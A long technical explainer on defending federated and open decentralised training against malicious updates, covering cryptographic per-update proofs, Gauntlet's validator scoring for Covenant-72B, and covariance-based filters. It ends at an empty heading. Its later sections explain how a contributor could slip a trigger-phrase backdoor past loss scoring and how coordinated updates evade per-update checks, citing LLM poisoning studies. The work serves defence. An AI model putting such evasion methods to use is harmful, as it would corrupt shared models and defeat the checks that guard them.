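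Compression alone can't make proofs about client updates practical for large models. It already reduced EIFFeL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by some amount, and a billion parameters would have to shrink by a factor of 100,000 to fit into 10,000 numbers. If clients prove something about a compressed vector, the server must either sum the compressed vectors or obtain a second proof that each full update matches its compressed version. For large models, training and checking only a small set of added parameters is probably more plausible.

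### Aborting a round or removing an update

Detecting bad updates without being able to remove them takes fewer resources. RoFL, which Burkhalter, Lycklama and colleagues published in 2021, has each client prove that its hidden update stays within a norm limit. It uses Bulletproofs, a proof system especially efficient at showing that numbers lie in a given range. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL's efficiency depends on these range proofs, so it could not check other predicates as efficiently. RoFL also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

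The bigger problem is that in RoFL, the server has to abandon the round if any client's proof fails. As in the simple masking scheme with the secret number 40, the masks cancel only when every client's contribution is in the sum, so the server can't leave out the contribution whose proof failed.

This allows a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker stops the training instead of corrupting the model. One invalid update per round is enough. If 1% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 100 at random, about 63% of rounds will contain at least one malicious client. The server could ban the sender and start again, but an attacker with 50 accounts could waste 50 rounds by having them fail one at a time. A faulty client that sends an invalid update by accident would have the same effect.

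EIFFeL avoids this because each update has its own shares, so clients can leave the shares of rejected updates out of their totals. If between a third and a half of the clients are malicious, EIFFeL can still detect bad updates but cannot remove them.

### Cheaper removal with a narrower rule

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and Karthikeyan, 2025) aims to make removal practical. The paper criticises EIFFeL because each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. It also compares Armadillo with ACORN-robust, which puts a modest load on each client but needs 9 to 13 exchanges between server and clients to sum the updates of 1,000 clients. At each exchange the server must wait for slow devices, which can take longer than the computation. Armadillo needs three exchanges, regardless of the number of clients.

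The scheme encrypts each update so that adding the encrypted values adds both the updates and the keys. In a toy version, the encrypted value is the update plus 7 times a secret key. One client has update 3 and key 5 and sends 38, and another has update 4 and key 2 and sends 18. The server adds these to get 56. If it then learns that the keys add up to 7, it subtracts 49 to get 7, the sum of the updates. The real scheme also adds random noise, and it hides a very long vector with a short key, so summing the keys takes much less work than summing the updates. A sample of clients helps the server sum the keys. Each client proves that it used the same key for the encryption and the key sum, and that its update is within the norm limit. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails.

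Ma and colleagues prove that in their system, Armadillo, malicious clients can affect the result only by choosing which valid update to send. This is about as much as any input check can guarantee. The proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn secrets and collude with some of the clients. Their experiments allow for at most 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts. Armadillo needed about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust but completed a sum up to 8.9 times faster, because it uses fewer rounds of communication.

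Armadillo can enforce only a limit on an update's length or on its largest entry. This is useful, partly because some defences that add noise to the aggregate depend on such a limit, but a client can flip the sign of its update and still pass the check.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of cryptography to check an update's direction as well as its size. Clients prove that a hidden update meets limits on its norm and on its cosine similarity to a public reference. The proofs rely on lattice problems, which are meant to be hard for quantum computers too. An operator could use these proofs to enforce both the norm bound and the cosine test, which together kept updates a and d in the earlier table and removed b and c.

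### Testing an update on other clients' data

The server needs labelled examples to test directly how accurate an update makes the model, but it may have none that resemble its users' data. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses examples held by the clients, which are the right kind of data but must stay private.

Each client splits its update and a random sample of its training data into shares, and sends them to a group of computers that calculate on the shares using secure multi-party computation. For each update, the group picks a check committee of 2k + 1 clients, where k is the number of malicious clients, and tests the update on the committee's data. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the committee has 21 members, at least 11 of them honest. The test could, for example, measure the updated model's accuracy on each member's examples. The resulting score sets the update's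 weight in the aggregate.

This method meets the strict definition of a per-update check only if the group fixes the validation data before the update arrives and uses a fixed rule to accept or reject the update based on its score. Unlike with EIFFeL's public predicate, an honest client cannot test its own update in advance. Attackers cannot either, which is an advantage of the method.

The direct test seems to help. Choi and colleagues report up to 50% better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive attacker. When they switched the clients' data during training from MNIST's handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, earlier methods lost as much as 30% accuracy or stopped improving. SLVR adapted because its validation data changed too.

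In return, the operator must trust more parties. The protocol is secure only if fewer than half of the computers in the group are corrupt. In one version even the corrupt computers must follow the protocol, while a stronger version allows them to deviate from it. Even then, the result is guaranteed to be correct only if the protocol finishes, and a single corrupt computer may be able to halt it. That brings back the denial-of-service problem, although the attacker would now need to control one of a few computers instead of one of many phones. The computation is also inherently heavy, because the group must run the model on shared data for every update and every committee member.

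Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rejected designs with several independent servers as unrealistic. They argued that Meta, for instance, would have to find a company such as Google willing to do half the work of training Meta's model. SLVR can draw its group of computers from the clients instead, and a consortium of hospitals or banks could supply the group fairly easily.

### When the clients don't trust the server

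In some projects the server is allowed to read the updates, but the clients want evidence that it filtered and averaged them properly. Without that evidence, the server's operator could exclude one hospital's data by calling its update an outlier. Lesaignoux and colleagues (September 2026) address this case.

Each client publishes a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and the client gives the server the means to read the value. The server filters the updates by their cosine similarity to the sum of all the updates. It publishes proofs that it computed the similarities and applied the threshold correctly, and that it averaged exactly the updates that passed. Anyone can check these proofs. The server can't omit a client, because the proof has to cover every signed commitment posted before the deadline.

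The published proofs don't reveal which clients the server rejected, or how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that this also deprives an adaptive attacker of feedback. In EIFFeL the list of rejected clients is public, so an attacker can at least confirm which of its clients passed.

The proof guarantees hold even if the server is malicious, but clients have no privacy from the server. The filter also assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious. Proofs took minutes to generate and verify and were hundreds of megabytes in size, which could suit hospitals that spend months collecting scans but not a fleet of phones. Restricting the filter to operations that need little computation to prove reduced accuracy only slightly. Averaged over six attacks and three datasets, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points below training without an attack, compared with 1.8 points for the same team's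 earlier FLAegis method, which is impractical to verify in this way.

### Rules about the client's data and training

Every predicate so far takes an update as its input. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a predicate also refer to other things that only the client has, such as its training data, its locally trained model, or information it kept from earlier rounds. The client first commits to these and then proves that they and the update together satisfy the predicate.

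In the simplest version, the client proves that w + u has a loss below an agreed limit on its own data. It also proves that the number of examples it reports, nᵢ, is the size of the dataset it committed to, so it cannot gain weight in the average by reporting a different number. Two other versions cover clients that learn a series of tasks and clients that each adapt the model to their own users.

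George and colleagues measured the costs with MNIST images and five clients, on a cloud machine with 32 processor threads:

| What the client proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on its own data is below a limit | 80 s | 0.9 s | 42 KB |
| Performance on earlier tasks stays within a limit | 542 s | 3.9 s | 2.2 MB |
| The shared update follows from the agreed personalisation objective | 640 s | 3.9 s | 2.2 MB |

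Checking a proof takes little time, which suits an auditor, but producing one takes very long, even for small amounts of data. The loss proof covered four images, and the personalisation proof covered two. A hospital with 10,000 scans could not use this method as it stands.

These three versions also leave the update visible and hide only the data behind it. A fourth version encrypts the update, and the client proves that the update's norm is within a limit, which takes 2.5 seconds. PoCoFL's design would let an operator apply a rich rule to a hidden update, but its experiments don't test that combination.

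George and colleagues make weaker trust assumptions than EIFFeL in some ways and stronger ones in others. The proofs hold against any number of malicious clients, and the server has to prove that it combined the recorded updates correctly. However, they assume that malicious clients don't work with the server, and they leave denial of service out of scope. The server could also drop an update before it is recorded.

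### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof establishes that the update satisfies the rule, but not that the rule is good, that the update helps the model or that the client's data are real. George and colleagues state that their system admits any contribution that satisfies the policy "even if it does not improve the model", and that a proof about committed data does not show that the data are "genuine or representative".

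Their experiments illustrate the first problem. When clients learned four tasks in turn, the rule against forgetting worked as intended, and final accuracy on the first task was 32.9%, compared with 18.8% without the rule. But final accuracy on the newest task was only 21.4%, compared with 28.5% without the rule, even though every update the server admitted had complied with it.

The protection the loss rule gives depends heavily on the client's data. George and colleagues tested the rule by having 20% of clients replace their models, in two of the 100 rounds, with one that always answers "0". Enforcing the rule raised final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%, because such a model has a high loss on ordinary digits. They ran this test without the cryptography and chose the loss limit by repeated trials. An adaptive attacker could easily evade the rule by committing to a dataset in which every image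 is labelled 0. The malicious model would then have almost no loss, and the proof would be valid. The attacker could also pad the dataset with copies to gain weight in the average.

George and colleagues suggest having clients register a commitment to their data when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same dataset. That would stop an attacker from inventing new data to suit each update, but not from registering false data at the start. Liu and colleagues instead watermark each training image with a code derived from its time, place and a server's identity, which only someone with the client's secret key can produce. They note that a valid mark shows only that a key holder vouched for those details, and that the image itself could still be fake. In a poisoning attack, the malicious client holds the key, so it could put valid marks on fake images.

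## Have such checks been used in an open training run?

At least one system, Gauntlet, has checked contributions in training runs that anyone could join. It scores, selects and pays contributors who train a large language model together over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a first model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

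The setting is easier than federated learning in two ways. Contributors train on public web text, so there is no private data to protect, and the checker, called a validator, can read every contribution. Gauntlet therefore does not need the cryptography that would be impractical for a model of this size. Contributors also draw their data from the same collection, so honest updates should differ less than updates from, say, a teenager's and a lawyer's phones.

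The setting is harder in one respect, because contributors can profit from pretending to work. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens.

### Scoring a contribution by its effect

The validator measures the model's loss, here its error in predicting the next token, on a small sample of training data. It then takes a small step along one contribution on a copy of the model and measures again:

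LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current shared model, D the data sample, Δ the contributor's pseudo-gradient and β the step size. The formula subtracts Δ because a pseudo-gradient points in the opposite direction to a client update u. If the step lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A contribution that raises the loss from 2.500 to 2.510 scores −0.010.

Lidin and colleagues set the step size β below the learning rate used in training, because one contribution is noisier than an average of many. Larger steps tended to produce negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

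This score is close to the Zeno+ score without its length penalty. An operator could turn it into a validation predicate by accepting only contributions that score above zero, but Gauntlet has no such threshold. A contributor's score can change greatly between neighbouring rounds even if it works in the same way, so the validator uses the scores to rank contributors.

Unlike the formula, the published algorithm also keeps only the sign of each entry in the pseudo-gradient, to match how the 1.2-billion run updated its model. Updates a and c from the earlier table, (0.9, 0.3) and (9, 3), would then get identical scores. The 2025 paper states that badly scaled contributions will often score poorly, but multiplying a whole contribution by ten doesn't change its score under this algorithm, so something other than LossScore has to control an update's length.

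### Did the contributor do its own work?

Contributors upload their pseudo-gradients to storage that everyone can read. A contributor could copy another's upload and submit it before the deadline, or register several accounts and send the same pseudo-gradient from each.

Gauntlet tries to catch copied updates without comparing updates to each other, by assigning each contributor its own portion of the data in every round. The validator computes LossScore on that portion and again on random data. An honest contributor's update might score 0.005 on its assigned data and 0.003 on the random data, because training helps most on the text it used. A copied update was trained on someone else's portion, so it should score about 0.003 on both.

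Noise can easily hide a gap that small in a single round. The validator therefore records only which score was higher and keeps a running average:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × sign(assigned score − random score)

The sign is +1 if the update improved the model more on the assigned data and −1 if it improved the model more on the random data. With γ at 0.9, a contributor that starts at 0 and passes every time moves to 0.1, then 0.19, and eventually close to 1. A copier gets +1 and −1 about equally often and stays near 0. Lidin and colleagues state that, in the version used for Covenant-72B, a contributor receives a negative score if its update improves the model more on random data than on its assigned data.

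Someone with ten accounts could exploit a gap in the test by training once on all ten portions and uploading the result ten times. That update would probably still favour each portion over random text, though by a smaller margin.

### The fast checks

Scoring the loss requires running the model, so the validator does it for only a few contributors per round. It runs faster checks on many more, confirming that each contribution arrived within a short window at the end of the round and has the right dimensions and data types.

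Each contributor also sends two parameter values from every block of its local model, to show that it is working from the current version. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each round moved a parameter up or down by the learning rate α, so dividing the average difference between the contributor's values and the validator's by α gives roughly the number of steps between the two models. If α is 0.001 and the average difference is 0.004, the result is 4, which is above the limit of 3 that Lidin and colleagues used.

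Failing any fast check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its original value. These checks are good at finding broken or slow machines, but they would do little to stop an attacker, who can download the current model, report the correct values, upload on time and still send any vector in the right format.

### From scores to a place in the average

The validator turns each round's LossScores into a lasting rating with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. A contributor's rating depends on its rank among those scored in the same round. This smooths out the noise but discards the actual values of the scores. Suppose four contributors score 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. A fifth comes last whether it scores 0.0005 or −2, although only the second score suggests sabotage. Similarly, if all five contributions are harmful, one of them still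 ranks first.

The final score is the rating multiplied by μ. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the average included only the 15 contributors with the highest final scores, weighted equally. Covenant-72B included at most 20 contributors.

Before averaging, the first run divided each selected contribution by its own norm. Covenant-72B instead scaled contributions relative to their median norm, so that a contribution with norm 50 could not dominate others with norms of about 1. This scaling is more important in Covenant-72B because its published update rule averages contributions without the sign step.

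Gauntlet thus mixes per-update checks with cross-update comparison:

| Part of Gauntlet | What the result depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| LossScore | One contribution, the current model, a data sample | Per-update score with no pass mark |
| Assigned against random data, one round | One contribution, the current model, two data samples | Per-update check |
| Timing, format and synchronisation | One submission and fixed limits | Per-update check |
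| Running average μ | The contributor's earlier rounds | Comparison across rounds |
| OpenSkill rating | Other contributors and earlier rounds | Comparison across both |
| Choice of the top 15 or 20 | Everyone's final scores | Comparison across contributors |
| Division by own norm (1.2-billion run) | One contribution | Rescaling without comparison |
| Scaling by median norm (Covenant-72B) | The norms of several contributions | Comparison across contributors |

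Validators use the per-update measurements mostly to compare contributors, and whether a contributor's next update is included in the average depends on its record. Lidin and colleagues report that the validators could score 5 contributors per round. If that is the total for all validators together, at least 10 of the 15 contributions in each average had no LossScore from that round, or at least 200,000 of 300,000 over 20,000 rounds.

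Contributors also have to trust whoever runs the main validator. Several validators can score contributions, but in the first run the one with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of top contributors and kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers start from. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the developers' progress report, describes this validator running out of memory during the 72-billion-parameter run, which could put contributors out of sync. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor, accusing one of the network's founders of holding far more control than the network's public image suggests. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* found no independent confirmation of this charge.

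### The models trained well

The 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. On easy school science questions, the Gauntlet model scored 59.2% and the conventional one 58.9%.

The comparison holds the number of training steps fixed, but not the amount of data. The conventional model used 120 billion tokens, while the Gauntlet contributors processed between 100 and 200 billion. Nobody knows the exact figure, because contributors send only pseudo-gradients and can process as much text as their hardware allows.

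Covenant-72B also holds up against two models of similar size trained in data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

The lead on MMLU came from a short final training phase on better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase, the model scored 62.5%, below both other models. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark notes that LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and estimates that Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips at a time, while current frontier models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands.

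These results show that an open run can produce a decent model and that no attack ruined the model. They are much weaker evidence that the checks work, because the benchmark scores would be the same whether Gauntlet had stopped many attacks or nobody had tried one.

### Did the checks resist attack?

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different contributors to Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them were combined. The rest were left out for reasons that included failed checks and low-quality work. Without a breakdown, we can't tell from these figures which of them were attackers and which had unreliable machines, or how many harmful contributions were accepted.

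The 2025 paper includes a controlled simulation. One simulated contributor trained on 400,000 tokens per round, the default amount. Another trained on 800,000, and a third paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. Gauntlet quickly rated the first contributor below the second and lowered the third's rating. This is useful evidence that Gauntlet rewards effort and detects a common fault, but the simulation didn't include an attacker trying to fool it.

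*SENTINEL* (2026) shows how such checks could be properly tested, though in a different kind of decentralised training where each worker handles one stage of the model. The experimenters made 25% of the workers at each stage malicious. They measured how many of the flagged workers were malicious, how many of the malicious workers were caught, and how long it took to ban them. When malicious workers sent random values as gradients, the system caught all of them after one step, with no false alarms. Random values are an easy case, but other researchers can compare their results with these and try to improve on them.

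The developers' claims for Gauntlet are vaguer. Covenant AI calls the system "battle-tested", and the 2025 paper states that normalising contributions "significantly reduced the impact" of faulty or malicious contributors in practice, but gives no figures. The live runs were a meaningful test against copying and skipping work, because real payments gave people a reason to do either. People who cheat for tokens want a high score and have no particular wish to harm the model, so the runs were a weaker test against saboteurs, who may be willing to lose money.

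No one appears to have independently tested Gauntlet against attackers either. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, says it rewards contributors "securely" but doesn't test that claim. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses nearly two years of data on the network's stakes and rewards. That analysis is relevant to who could take over the network, but not to whether a bad update could pass the checks. Clark discusses the model's quality.

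Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor can send a single bad update before the system downgrades it. Their example is a vector so large that including it once disrupts the average. Scaling the norms largely prevents this, but it doesn't stop a contributor from building up a good rating over many rounds and then sending a harmful update of normal length. Covenant-72B also scored only a subset of contributors each round. If that subset was five, as in the first run, each of the 24 active contributors would have had its loss scored about once every five rounds.

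The other weakness is that the scores never detect some malicious behaviour. Waiting for the next scoring round doesn't help, because the attacker can keep a good rating throughout.

### Why a loss score can miss a backdoor

A backdoor is the clearest example of harm that the scores can miss. Suppose a contributor trains honestly on its assigned data and also on texts that contain a secret trigger phrase. Its update lowers the loss on ordinary text by 0.003 but raises it by 5 on text with the trigger. If one text in a million contains the trigger, the expected score is about

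0.003 − 5/1,000,000 = 0.002995

The difference is far too small to see against the normal variation between rounds. In practice, the validator's small sample would almost certainly contain no trigger, so the difference would be zero. The assigned-data test doesn't help, because the attacker did train on its portion.

Recent experiments on language models suggest that the danger is real, although none of them used Gauntlet. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and behaved normally on clean inputs. If averaging contributions works roughly like pooling their data, one of 17 equal contributors would have to poison about 1.7% of its own data to reach 0.1% overall.

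*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) found that a single participant could pass a backdoor to others who had never seen a poisoned example. Those participants exchanged small sets of added parameters with each other, without a validator, so the result doesn't apply directly to a run that has one. A validator could expose such a backdoor by measuring the loss on text that contains the trigger, but it would have to guess the trigger.

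## How much harm can an accepted update still do?

A malicious client whose update passes the check still influences the average. The proofs in Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' EIFFeL guarantee only that each accepted update satisfies the predicate, so the predicate alone determines how much damage such an update can do.

### The limit on a single round

Suppose the server averages n accepted updates with equal weight, m of them from malicious clients, and the predicate limits every update to norm r. The malicious updates have the greatest effect when they all point the same way, and even then their sum has a length of at most mr. Their contribution to the average is therefore at most

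mr/n

With 10 malicious clients among 100 and r = 1, the malicious clients can together contribute at most 0.1 to the average. In the ten-client example, where an update of −100 pulled the average to −9.1, a limit of 2 caps the tenth client's contribution at 0.2. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, m/n becomes the malicious clients' share of the total weight.

The average can differ by twice as much, 2mr/n, from what it would have been if the same clients had behaved honestly, because each malicious client can replace an honest update of length r with its exact opposite.

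A norm-ball test accepts only updates within distance τ of a reference v, so m malicious clients out of n can pull the average away from v by at most mτ/n. A cosine test alone gives no such bound, because it ignores the length of the update.

### Adding up over rounds

Over T rounds, the malicious clients' contributions in one direction can total as much as Tmr/n. A contribution of 0.1 per round adds up to 100 after 1,000 rounds, which is 100 times the length of the longest update the server accepts. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, the expected total after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.1.

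These totals count only what the malicious clients add directly. Honest clients start each round from the shifted model, so their updates change too, and they often push back. As a simple model, let x be how far the attackers have moved the model in their chosen direction, and suppose the average honest update pulls it back by kx. Then in each round

change in x = (m/n) r − (1 − m/n) kx

With m/n = 0.1, r = 1 and k = 0.05, x levels off at about 2.2. With k = 0, it grows by 0.1 every round without bound. Honest clients do little to correct behaviour that their own data never elicit, such as the response to a backdoor's trigger. A small limit therefore gives less protection against a backdoor attack spread over many rounds than against an attempt to lower general accuracy.

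Even this model understates the possible harm to neural networks, because a shift early in training can lead honest clients towards a different final model. Neither total limits how different that final model may be.

### Small updates that agree with one another

Ten malicious clients out of 100 can contribute slightly more to the average than the 90 honest clients together, because honest updates largely cancel out. Suppose every update has length r. If the 90 honest updates are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √90 × r, or about 9.5r, and they contribute about 0.095r to the average. If the ten malicious clients all send the same update, they contribute 0.1r.

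Each malicious update has the same length as an honest one and may point in an ordinary direction. The malicious updates are unusual only in how closely they align with one another, which checking them one at a time cannot reveal.

In larger rounds, attackers need a smaller share of the clients, because honest updates cancel more thoroughly. The m aligned clients outweigh the n − m honest ones once m is greater than √(n − m), which takes 10 clients in a round of 100, 32 in 1,000 and 100 in 10,000.

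Real honest updates point partly in the same direction, or the model would not learn. Yan, Kuroda and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?*, using an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients per round. They divided the squared length of the updates' sum by the sum of their squared lengths. This ratio is 1 if the updates are at right angles to each other and 10 if they are identical. It was 1.19 in their main setting and stayed between 1.17 and 1.50 when they varied the heterogeneity of the clients' data a thousandfold.

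Most of the disagreement came from training on small random batches. When each client took one step using all its data, the ratio rose to 8.96, but the final model was 31% accurate, compared with 68% in the main setting.

For updates of equal length, a ratio of 1.19 means an average cosine similarity of about 0.02. Ninety honest updates with that similarity would together contribute about 0.16r to the average instead of 0.095r, so ten aligned malicious updates would still have about 60% of their combined effect.

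Yan and colleagues also separated the part of each update that the clients share from the part specific to one client. Their estimates imply that a typical update had a length of about 0.44, while the shared part had a length of only 0.064. A malicious update of length 0.44 pointing directly against the shared part could therefore cancel the shared part of nearly seven honest updates. If about 13% of clients sent such updates, they could stop the model's progress without any update being unusually long. A cosine test might reject updates that point directly against the shared part, although not ones at right angles to it. These figures come from one kind of network and one dataset, so the percentage will differ elsewhere.

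### An attack that no per-update check can detect

A cleverer predicate can't solve this problem in general. To see why, let every honest update be

u = μ + z

where μ is the average honest update and z is random noise, with d independent entries drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The attackers make one such draw, z\*, and all m malicious clients send μ + z\*.

If a per-update check rejects an honest update with probability p, it also rejects the malicious update with probability p, because both come from the same distribution. The other m − 1 copies make no difference, because the check can't compare them. A check with a fixed rule therefore accepts all m copies together with probability 1 − p. If it rejects 1% of honest updates, the attack succeeds in passing the check 99% of the time. To stop the attack half the time, a check would have to reject half of all honest updates.

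This part of the proof doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Attackers could train once on plausible data and send the result from every account they control. If the predicate is public, they can also test the update first and draw another if it fails.

The normal distribution is useful for calculating the damage. The average of all the updates is

μ + (1/n) Σ zᵢ over the honest clients + (m/n) z\*

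The squared length of z\* is the sum of d squares that average 1, so its length is about √d. The malicious clients therefore shift the average by about (m/n)√d. The honest clients' noise partly cancels in the average, leaving a length of about √(n − m) × √d / n.

With d = 10,000 parameters and n = 1,000 clients, of which m = 100 are attackers, the attackers shift the average by about 10, compared with about 3 from honest noise. The combined error is about 10.4, the same as in a fully honest round with only 92 clients instead of 1,000.

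The shift goes in a random direction, so this version of the attack wastes effort but doesn't install a backdoor. Attackers can aim the shift a little by making k draws and keeping the one that goes furthest in the direction they want. If the check rejects a single draw with probability p, it rejects the chosen one with probability at most kp, because the chosen draw can fail only if at least one of the k draws would fail. With ten draws and p = 1%, the chosen draw still passes at least 90% of the time.

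The best of ten draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations in the desired direction. It shifts the average by about 0.15, while honest noise typically shifts it by 0.03. Over 100 rounds, the deliberate shifts would add up to about 15 if they all passed, while the honest noise would partly cancel and reach about 0.3.

### What the server sees when it looks at the updates together

The same attack is obvious to a server that can examine all 1,000 updates at once. Take each update's noise and measure how far it extends in the direction of z\*. The 100 malicious updates are all at about 100. The honest ones scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, and the mean of all the updates is 10. The variance in that direction is

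0.1 × (100 − 10)² + 0.9 × (10² + 1) ≈ 900

Honest updates have a variance of 1 in any direction chosen beforehand. But with d = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1,000 updates, they will always spread out more in some direction by chance. The largest such variance is about (1 + √(d/n))², or 17, according to random-matrix theory. A variance of 900 is far above that.

The server can find z\* without knowing it in advance by computing the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of entries varies together across the updates. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance.

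The server could also simply look for identical updates, but attackers can disguise the copies. Each malicious client can send

μ + √ρ z\* + √(1 − ρ) zᵢ

with its own noise zᵢ and a number ρ between 0 and 1. Each update still has exactly the honest distribution, so the proof still applies. The shared shift falls to about 10√ρ, and the variance it creates falls to about 900ρ. To bring that variance down to 17, the attackers need ρ to be about 0.02, which reduces the shift to about 1.4, less than half the honest noise. They can hide from the joint view, but only by giving up most of the damage.

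### Removing outliers one by one and removing them jointly

Statisticians met the same problem in estimating the mean of contaminated data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that outliers "cannot be identified at an individual level" even when they move the mean considerably. In their d-dimensional example, the honest points lie about √d from the true mean, each in its own direction. An attacker who controls a share ε of the points can shift the sample mean by about ε√d by placing them all at distance √d in one direction. Removing points at that distance would also remove most of the honest ones.

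Comparing updates with one another isn't always enough either. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the entry-by-entry median and the geometric median can also leave an error that grows with √d.

Filters based on the joint covariance avoid this growth. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average at least δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least δ²/ε to the variance around it. In the example above, δ = 10 and ε = 0.1 give a distance of 100 and an added variance of 1,000. The variance of 900 is smaller because the server measures it around the shifted mean.

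The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance of the points and find the direction of greatest variance.
2. If that variance is about as large as honest data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction and go back to step 1. In the randomised version, a point that lies further out is more likely to be removed.

The filter also removes some honest points, but it is guaranteed to remove at least as many outliers on average. Outliers that don't create unusual variance can stay, because they can't move the mean far.

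When honest data has normal-like tails and a known covariance, scaled so that the variance is 1 in every direction, the remaining error is proportional to ε√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.15 in any dimension, while ε√d is 10 at d = 10,000. If the honest variance is only known to be at most σ² in every direction, the error is proportional to σ√ε. Both results leave out constant factors.

These guarantees assume that the honest points are independent draws from one distribution, which is questionable when clients have heterogeneous data. They also require many points, on the order of d/ε² for normal-like data and d/ε for bounded-variance data. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million and 100,000 updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even at d/ε, the image classifier with 1.66 million parameters from McMahan and colleagues would need about 17 million updates per round,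 while a typical cross-device round has at most 5,000. A filter may still catch an obvious attack, as in the example with 1,000 updates, but the general theorems don't guarantee that it will.

### What joint filters cost

The covariance matrix has d² entries. For the same image classifier, storing it in full at four bytes per entry would take about 11 TB. According to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, an entry-by-entry median takes a number of operations proportional to nd, while their standard filter takes about εn²d³. For d = 10,000, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷ operations for the median and 10¹⁷ for the filter, again ignoring constant factors. They note that faster versions of the filter exist in theory.

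Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of about 1,000 entries and filter each chunk separately. Splitting the update removes the guarantee, because small errors in many chunks add up. An update with 260,000 entries has about 260 chunks, and if the error in each chunk has the same length, the total error is about 16 times as long as the error in one chunk.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) avoids chunking with a filter called RandEigen. The filter compresses the updates with a random projection, finds the direction in which the compressed updates vary most, and removes the corresponding full updates. It stops when the greatest variance settles, so the server doesn't need to know the variance of the honest updates in advance. The running time grows roughly in proportion to nd.

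With 100 clients training an image classifier of about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round, while the chunked filters took about 37. When 20% of clients used an attack designed to beat such filters, accuracy on MNIST was 93.4% with RandEigen and about 10% with the chunked versions. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) also cites the memory problem and uses RandEigen in its own system.

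RandEigen's experiments are more convincing than its formal bound. Lee and colleagues prove that, if fewer than one client in twelve is malicious, the expected error is at most

√20 × (2/ε + 2)

times the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. This doesn't grow with d, but at ε = 1/12 it is about 116. In the 10,000-dimensional example, the same share of attackers would shift an undefended average by only about 8. The bound also increases as ε gets smaller, which suggests that it is far from tight. In addition, Lee and colleagues caution that some attacks may achieve their aim without biasing any single step much, and that their defence doesn't cover these.

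*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random projection to speed up rules based on distances, such as Krum and the geometric median. The server compares compressed updates to give each client a weight, then applies the weights to the full updates. This takes about as much computation as reading the updates once, but it weakens the guarantee, because the part of the error bound due to attackers grows by a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η), where η is the tolerated distortion of squared lengths.

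With 100 clients and a 1% chance of failure in a round, the formula requires about 8,000 numbers per compressed update for η = 0.5, which triples that part of the bound. For η = 0.1, which raises it by only 22%, the formula requires about 200,000 numbers. Compressing to 200,000 is a large reduction for a billion-parameter model but a small one for the 260,000-parameter classifier. The projection makes these rules faster, but they remain weak in high dimensions because the bound still depends on the total variance of the honest updates, which usually grows with d.

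### Choosing the limit

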